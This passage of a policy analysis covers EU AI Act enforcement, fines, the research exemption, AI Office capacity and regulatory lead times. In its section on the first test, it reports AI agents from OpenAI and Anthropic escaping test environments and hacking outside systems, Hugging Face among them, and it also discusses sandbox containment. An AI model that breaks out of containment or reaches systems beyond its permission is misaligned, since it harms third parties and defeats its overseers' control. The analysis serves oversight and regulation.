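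If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission's procedural rules let the Office ask for the source code, the weights and the same levels of access as the provider's own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the testing, which is a sensible precaution because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to answer them.

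The Commission can then request changes, and it can fine a company that ignores the request. In the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the clause on requests to comply with the Act covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model first and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55, which gives the provider a reason to act sooner.

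Under the wording of Article 93, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without evaluating it first. In an emergency, its procedural rules allow faster interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. A provider might argue that procedural rules cannot create this power, since the Act's articles on these proceedings do not mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

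Many cases may end in a settlement. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and drop the matter. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their behaviour without any finding that they broke the rules. A settlement makes the model safer sooner but leaves open what the law required.

### What a fine could cost, and how a provider can defend itself

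The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets a single maximum fine for every type of breach, which is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or access, but this does not appear in the Commission's text.

A provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million, or about 11 days of turnover. If the Commission considered €200 million right for the breach and took off a quarter because the company had kept most of its commitments under the Code of Practice, the fine would be €150 million. The €200 million starting point and the one-quarter reduction are invented, because the Act has no formula for setting fines. It only requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality,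 and any relevant commitments.

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with €200 million, it amounts to 7.5% of turnover. EU competition law counts turnover in the year before the decision. If the Commission does the same here, a larger company that doubles its sales during a long investigation also doubles its maximum fine.

Losing access to the EU market would probably hurt the largest developers more than a fine. But it would also hurt European businesses that had built products on their models, so the Commission would find a threat to cut off access harder to carry out.

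Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. Three weeks is short for answering a case that officials may have spent a year preparing, although the provider can ask for more time. Once it has the findings, the provider can also see the Commission's file. The provider's own staff see documents with other companies' secrets removed, while named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions.

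Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces a clause that gives providers further rights, borrowed from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. That regulation requires authorities to give reasons for a measure. Unless the matter is urgent, they must also normally hear the company first and give it at least ten working days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

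### The first test

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and entered the systems of three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September. Reports of possible EU investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

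OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the most damaging public evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings, or did not act on them. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and a company that knew of a problem for weeks would struggle to deny negligence, if the Act applied to the tests at all.

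On 31 July Commission officials confirmed that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies had briefed the Commission by then, according to a second Reuters report by Foo (2026). Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. It isn't clear whether OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public.

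The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to developers it did not name. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had not asked every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). On 9 October she told the Commission's scientific panel that the requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026)).

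The panel held a special meeting that day on models escaping control, how easily people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the two companies and the summer's incidents. The AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

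Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc dates the requests about the incidents to October, so they may have been a second round after those of August.

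News reports in October described the Commission as investigating, which is true in the everyday sense, but by 6 December it had not announced a decision to open formal proceedings. Opening them would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, without having decided that either company had broken the law. The Commission can question a provider or test its model without opening formal proceedings.

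### Whether the research exemption covers the tests

Both incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack therefore probably falls outside the Act's duty to report serious incidents. Two other passages support that view. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) makes a similar exception, and under Recital 25 the Act should respect freedom of science and not hold back product development before a release.

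The case for applying the Act starts with Article 55 itself. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Several recitals point the same way:

- **Recital 110** recognises that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life.
- **Recital 114** calls for evaluations before a model's first release in particular, and for measures throughout its life.
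- **Recital 115** does the same for cybersecurity.

Either side can quote recital 97, which says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but also that the definition should not cover models used only for research before release.

The recitals cannot settle this alone, because EU courts use them to interpret articles but not to override them. The main conflict is therefore between the exemption in Article 2(8) and the mention of development in Article 55. The two are consistent if the duties apply to a company that has released a model or plans to, and require it to manage risks from developing that model. This reading is close to the Commission's guidelines, which treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. The exemption would still protect a prototype that the company never intends to release.

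Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models they never release publicly. This is more plausible for a model that a company uses to serve customers than for one that its staff only test.

Whether an incident must be reported may therefore depend on which model was involved. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the OpenAI incident reportable but thinks future ones may not be. The Next Web suggests that the reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work. These views are compatible if more than one model took part and the Act covered only some of them. An incident involving only an unreleased prototype would then be easier to keep from regulators than one that also involved a product on sale, even if the prototype was more dangerous.

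The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents did reach real systems, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A company that meant to run a simulation and lost control of it was probably not conducting such a trial. The argument that it was would be stronger if the company had knowingly given the agent internet access.

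The Commission might avoid ruling on whether the test itself was covered by concentrating on models already on sale. It could ask whether a company took account of the escapes when it assessed the risks of its released models, particularly if those models shared training methods or weaknesses with the ones involved. This would also help because the incidents happened before the Commission could fine anyone. Any misleading answers to the requests would be simpler still to punish, because the companies answered after August and Article 101 treats such answers as a separate breach.

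There are good policy reasons for some exemption. A university or startup should be able to try out an idea without regulatory paperwork, and a company that fears a fine for every failed test may test less or disclose less. Other laws, including those on hacking and liability, still apply during research, but they mostly operate after someone has been harmed, whereas Article 55 is meant to make a company reduce the risk beforehand. Tests of frontier models can now affect people outside the laboratory, so a blanket exemption for such tests seems hard to justify. A narrower exemption could cover tests that stay contained and require companies to report any that do not.

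### Staff, money and access to models

In a reply to a member of the Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 31 July the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

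The Office's total staff already seems to exceed the 160 people that Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, but that total includes people who promote AI or work on other parts of the Act. The safety unit had about a quarter of the recommended number. If all 38 newcomers joined it, it would have about half, with three years left to reach the target. There seems to be no public figure for the Office's enforcement budget, so Pour Demain's warning about money is harder to check.

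The Office's workload is also growing. According to the European Commission, it now supervises AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A large number of complaints about chatbots could take up staff who would otherwise examine whether a model can escape a test.

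Outside experts can help the AI Office, which has hired Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The scientific panel has 60 members, most of them academics, and can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. When it appoints other evaluators, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This rule protects their independence, but leading developers hire many of the few people who can test frontier models well, so the most experienced candidates may also have the most conflicts of interest.

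Access to models may be a bigger problem for the AI Office than headcount. The Next Web reported that before August, the office and its evaluators struggled to obtain some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with strong cyber capabilities, while the EU was still pressing Anthropic for Mythos. A company could gain goodwill by cooperating where a rival had not, but the Commission had to depend on such offers.

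The EU's access to models has since improved. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which it received within days of each other (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). Getting one of them took months of negotiation, which suggests that the companies granted access by agreement. Their cooperation is little evidence of how quickly the AI Office could get a model from an unwilling provider under Article 92. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access, which would help if it specified how many days a company has to provide a model and what testers can examine.

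### Pressure from the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies in the first test, are both American. According to McNeil, recent large EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, and The Next Web observes that the United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. A fine on either company could therefore lead the United States to retaliate against European exporters that have nothing to do with AI. The EU also relies heavily on American software, so if it restricted a leading model, it would have few ready replacements.

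This case may be easier to defend in Washington than most. The administration's AI task force has told companies to report similar incidents, so American officials can hardly argue that only Europeans are concerned about them. They could still object to a European authority punishing the companies. If the Commission postpones its decision to January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it gave way to pressure, found the research exemption difficult or needed more time to read the replies.

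The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that it will open cases against large American companies but take a long time to finish them. Lawfare notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect in August 2023, but issued no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. At that pace, an AI case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine near the end of 2028, by which time the companies will have replaced the models involved several times. Early access and binding commitments will probably do more to reduce frontier risk than the eventual fine.

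### What would count as evidence that enforcement works

The number of requests the AI Office sends is poor evidence of whether enforcement is working, because a company can answer all of them without changing anything. Large fines are not much better evidence, because they might deter other companies or might show that the Office acted too late.

A better sign would be a specific change that a company made because of the Office. For example, a binding commitment might require a developer to stop a test as soon as an agent reaches an outside system, with an independent expert checking that the shutdown works. Lawfare similarly argues that accepting vague assurances in early dialogues would teach providers that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. Even a precise commitment might not result from the Office's intervention, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had strong reasons to improve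 containment after the summer. Researchers would need to compare what the companies had already planned with what they agreed to do after the Office intervened.

The speed of reporting is easier to measure. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Office published how long companies took, without disclosing sensitive details, outsiders could see whether the Office now learns of incidents before they appear on a company's blog. The Office could also publish how long it waits for usable access after requesting a model. Negotiations over access took months in 2026, so a wait of days would be a clear improvement.

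The most convincing evidence would be an evaluation in which the Office's testers found a danger the provider had missed, and the provider fixed it before anyone was harmed. Fewer disclosed escapes would be more ambiguous, because companies might have contained their models better or might have learned from the first investigations to disclose less.

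## What a long lead time does to companies, regulators and risk

Legislators delay a rule so that companies can prepare to follow it and officials to enforce it. But companies can also use the time to rush out a product, lobby for a later date or do nothing, and the regulator can lose political support. AI models also keep improving during the delay, so the rule may fit them badly by the time it takes effect.

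### How companies use the time

| Response | When it makes sense for the company | Likely effect on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply early** | It already does most of what the rule requires, or changing a finished product later would cost more. | Falls before the rule applies |
| **Wait** | The text may still change, or the date may slip. | Stays the same until late in the period |
| **Hurry a release** | The rule exempts products already on sale, and the product is nearly ready. | Rises if the company cuts testing |
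| **Lobby for delay** | Compliance is costly for the whole industry, and the date looks movable. | Depends on whether the extra time produces a better rule |
| **Withhold the product** | The market is small compared with the cost of compliance. | Falls a little in that market, hardly changes elsewhere |

One company can do several of these at once. A developer might hire a safety team immediately, because it would need one under any version of the rule, but put off buying a testing tool that only the current draft requires.

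A delay benefits every company in an industry, including those that did not lobby for it, so companies often leave the lobbying to trade associations. Companies that have already paid to comply have an interest in keeping the deadline, and their investment can make others more likely to believe it will hold. Brent Hickman, an equipment manager at the truck-stop company Pilot, told Heavy Duty Trucking that some in the industry had hoped the 2027 US emission standards would disappear. He expected them to go ahead because truck makers had already put the technology in place.

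Withholding a product from a market is a drastic step for a large AI developer, because rivals would take its customers there. It is easier for a company that earns little in that market. When the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, began to apply in May 2018 after two years' notice, the *Los Angeles Times* and several other American newspapers blocked European readers.

A developer that wants to stay out of the EU also has to say so explicitly. Suppose it supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), the developer generally remains the provider under the AI Act unless it has "clearly and unequivocally" excluded use in the EU. If it has, the Canadian company generally takes on the provider's duties, even though it did not build the model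 and may not be able to test it properly.

### The incentive to hurry a release

A company gains by bringing a release forward to qualify for grandfathering if

c × m > h

where c is the compliance cost it avoids each month, m is the number of grandfathered months and h is the cost of haste, such as overtime, a worse product or damage to its reputation.

The hypothetical developer Alder would get 24 months of grandfathering if it released its model A2 before the duty applied on 1 April 2029. If testing and record-keeping for A2 would cost €300,000 a month, Alder could save €7.2 million. If bringing the release forward costs €2 million a week, doing so is worthwhile for up to about three and a half weeks. Alder would therefore rush A2 if the release was planned for mid-April, but not if it was planned for June.

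This overstates the gain for most frontier models, because companies replace them quickly. If Alder planned to withdraw A2 after a year, the exemption would save only €3.6 million and justify rushing by less than two weeks.

The gain also depends on whether the company would have obeyed the rule. In Alder's case, nobody can punish a breach until 1 April 2030. A company that ignored the duty until then, and sold its model for only a year, would pay nothing with or without grandfathering. A gap between when a rule applies and when it is enforced therefore weakens the incentive to hurry, but only for companies that would have broken the rule anyway.

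Under the EU rule, a general-purpose model released on 1 August 2025 got 24 months to comply, and one released the next day got none. If the exemption had been worth much, companies with nearly finished models should have released them in late July. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks how well leading models perform, added xAI's Grok 4 on 20 July. In early August it added three models that had missed the cut-off by a few days: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both released on 5 August, and GPT-5, released on 7 August.

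OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did not think it was worth releasing these models a few days sooner to get the exemption. Both had signed the Code of Practice and already had safety frameworks, so much of the work they would have avoided was the extra work for each model. They also faced no fines for the first year. But four models are too few to rule out a rush to qualify for the exemption, particularly among smaller companies that would have been spared more work, and METR does not claim to list every important model. Grok 4 may have come out in July for reasons unrelated to the AI Act.

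Anthropic may also have had nothing to gain. If Claude Opus 4.1 is a further development of Claude Opus 4, as its name suggests, it probably kept that model's 2027 deadline under the European Commission's guidelines.

Companies also have another reason to hurry. A company could release an early version before a cut-off, improve it for two years and argue that the exemption still applied. A weak first version would then matter less, because the company could fix it later. Clifford Chance thinks the guidelines support this argument but do not settle it. A new large training run would end the exemption. Earlier working documents were stricter, and would also have counted a provider's changes as a new model if they used more than a third of the original training compute.

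### What truck buyers did before new emission standards

Researchers have much better data on American truck buyers than on AI developers. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, studied monthly US sales of the heaviest freight trucks from 1991 to 2015. They estimated normal sales from oil prices, economic output, the year and the season, then looked for unusual sales around July 2007, which they give as the date a strict new emission standard took effect.

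In the seven months before the standard, buyers bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than the model would otherwise predict, or about 31% of average monthly sales of 14,367. In the seven months after, they bought about 5,230 fewer a month, or about 36%. The two roughly cancel out, which suggests that buyers mostly brought forward purchases they would have made anyway.

The cost buyers avoided was fairly small. Industry forecasts put the price increase at $7,000 to $10,000, on trucks that could cost well over $100,000. Buyers had known about the standard since 2001, but the unusual sales came only in the last months before it took effect, so six years' notice did not spread the purchases out.

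The size of the rush is uncertain. Oil prices were swinging at the time, and the estimated rise before the standard ranges from 2,248 to 7,376 trucks a month, depending on how many months the researchers count. The study also has no control group. Lam and Bausell (2007) found a similar pattern before an earlier standard, with truck production in the US and Canada 20% to 23% higher in the six months before companies had to comply, but they said only that early buying might explain it.

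The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and reached a different conclusion. It found some significant effects around four engine standards, but its results generally did not support a rush followed by a slump. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected light vehicles as a comparison because oil prices and the economy affect sales of light vehicles and heavy trucks differently. That objection is reasonable, but a study with no comparison group also has problems. The 2007 rush was probably real, though perhaps smaller than the central estimate.

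The trucking evidence applies best to AI products that customers buy once and keep, such as recruitment software, and to models with public weights.

It applies less well to a frontier model that customers rent month by month. The provider decides when to release or withdraw the model, so a customer gains little by signing up early. Truck makers could also meet a rush by building more of the same truck, but an AI developer has to finish a new model sooner, which it can do by testing the model less. A truck bought early was usually cleaner than the one it replaced, which offset part of the environmental harm. A hurried AI model usually replaces a less capable one, so it may bring more risk.

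### What regulators gain and lose

Lead time helps a regulator most when it knows what to do and mainly lacks people and equipment. Part of the preparation is setting up basic systems, such as a secure way to receive reports. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct companies to EU SEND, a secure platform for sending the AI Office notifications, incident reports and safety frameworks. Companies that have not signed the Code also use it to explain how they intend to comply. A five-day reporting deadline would be much less effective if companies had to spend part of that time finding a secure way to send the report.

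Hiring early is usually a good use of a regulator's time, because new staff can help write the guidance and get to know the companies. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model with tasks it already has, and a regulator that starts from nothing needs far longer. But tests finished two years before a rule applies may be too easy for the best models by the time it does, so the regulator would do better to choose the final tests late.

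Political support is harder to maintain over a long lead time. It is often strongest after an incident, when companies find it awkward to object. By the time the rule takes effect, an election may have removed its sponsors, and the products it covers may have millions of users who do not want to lose them. The risk of losing support is greatest when a few well-organised companies bear the cost and the benefit is spread thinly across the public.

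Support can also grow during a delay. A new incident may show that the rule is needed, and early reports from companies may identify a specific problem where there had been only a vague fear. A regulator is more likely to keep its support if at least one useful duty starts early, because legislators can then defend something the law already does.

### How far models move in the meantime

METR measures AI progress partly with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, judged by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over a lead time of T months it grows by a factor of

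2^(T/d)

For example, over a lead time of 18 months, the horizon grows about 23-fold if it doubles every four months and about six-fold if it doubles every seven.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days when the trend is measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

| Lead time | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
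|---|---|---|---|
| **12 months** (the EU's gap between application and enforcement) | About 4-fold | About 7-fold | About 17-fold |
| **18 months** (the time allowed for drafting China's agent standard) | About 7-fold | About 18-fold | About 71-fold |
| **24 months** (the EU's extra time for older models) | About 13-fold | About 48-fold | About 290-fold |

The range is wide because small differences in the doubling time compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But even a 10% error in a doubling time of 131 days would put growth over 18 months anywhere from 14-fold to 25-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain than the doubling time, because a consistent error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,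 according to the same reanalysis.

Progress may have accelerated since METR published these figures in January. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from later that month, warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

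Simply halving the doubling time would be a mistake, because that estimate draws on a different index of capability. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Legislators would need some of that evidence to choose a lead time, which is a reason to give a regulator the right to request it as soon as a law enters into force.

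The growth figures are most useful for estimating how quickly a test will go out of date. METR puts GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes and warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Going from 214 minutes to 16 hours takes just over two doublings, or about 284 days at the trend since 2023. METR posted the warning when it added Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, 275 days after adding GPT-5. If a Chinese or European committee had adopted those tasks in August 2025 for a standard due 18 months later, the tasks would have become inadequate halfway through that period.

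#### Why capability growth is not risk growth

An 18-fold longer time horizon does not make a model 18 times as dangerous. METR measures time horizons using tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. The results provide some evidence about the risk of cyberattacks but much weaker evidence about the risk of biological weapons or manipulation.

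Equal proportional increases in task length are not equally difficult for AI systems either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for the systems barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progress from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than from half an hour to five hours, although both are ten-fold increases.

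Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is quite different from these tests. He compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The comparison converts scores from one index into time horizons, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

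Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out much of what determines risk, including who can use a model, which systems it can reach and how well its safeguards work. Risk might also barely change through several doublings and then jump when a model first gives a novice the missing step for making a weapon. Some risks may fall, for instance if defenders use better models to repair software flaws before attackers find them. A long lead time is still dangerous, because nobody can be sure in advance which doubling will sharply raise risk.

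### Ways to make the wait less risky

Regulators can publish interim guidance soon after they announce a rule. Willing companies then know what to do, and officials find out which parts work in practice. But a reckless company can ignore guidance, and a careful one may waste money if the final rule turns out differently. To address the risk of wasted money, officials could promise some credit for following the guidance in good faith, as the European Commission did for signatories of its Code. They would have to publish the guidance much earlier than the Commission did.

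A legislature can also phase duties in. In a summary of their truck study, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in standards or giving credits for early compliance, because a sudden rise in cost makes people rush. For frontier AI, duties to notify, report incidents and keep records could start first, since they don't depend on reliable tests. The EU did this with notifications. According to Clifford Chance, the European Commission expected them from August 2025, even for models that companies were still training or planning. But every later date gives companies another chance to lobby, and legislators may never get to the costly duties. Phasing is still worth doing, because a regulator that receives early notifications will know much more about the models when it writes the harder rules.

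Ending grandfathering for the most capable models would remove the main incentive to hurry. It would affect few companies, since Clifford Chance notes that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Two extra years may not be enough to make providers of older models ready anyway. PPC Land reports that the Commission accepts they "may face various challenges" in meeting the August 2027 deadline.

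The companies could fairly object that they had released their models lawfully, and their customers might suddenly lose a product they depended on. A short exemption would address most of these concerns. If Alder got three months instead of 24, grandfathering would save it €900,000 and justify rushing by only about three days. Legislators would also need to decide when an improved model counts as new, or companies could keep extending the exemption. The abandoned one-third test would be a start, though it would miss small but dangerous changes.

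Emergency powers could cover the months before the ordinary duties apply. An authority with good evidence of imminent, severe harm might be able to restrict a model from the day the law enters into force. Critics can reasonably worry that a new authority with few staff and no agreed tests would act on weak evidence or political instructions. To reduce that risk, the law could require the authority to publish its reasons, let the company go to court at once, and end each order after 30 days unless a judge extended it. The power would be of little use unless companies had to report dangerous models, and it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

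Scheduled reviews help legislators correct outdated rules, but a review every two years looks slow compared with the growth figures and gives lobbyists a fixed date for trying to weaken the rules. It might be better to trigger a review by an event, such as the best models passing nearly all the tests in a standard. Companies would then have some reason to hide good results, so an outside evaluator would have to run the tests.

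The fastest remedy is to let a regulator update technical details without a new law. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that it can change the AI Act's thresholds for systemic-risk models, or add benchmarks, through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers in the Act and which the Parliament or the Council can block. Guidelines are even easier to change. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² operations for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. It raised this tenfold after a public consultation because the smaller models on its list of examples had come from non-commercial researchers.

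That change was sensible, but it shows why companies worry about this kind of power. A developer can plan a training run under one threshold and find that another applies when the model is finished. A regulator can also raise a threshold because of lobbying, with less public debate than a legislature would need. Legislators could require the regulator to publish its reasons and give a few months' notice before any change that adds duties. The notice period would also be a lead time, so it should be shorter than the time it takes for the tests to go out of date.
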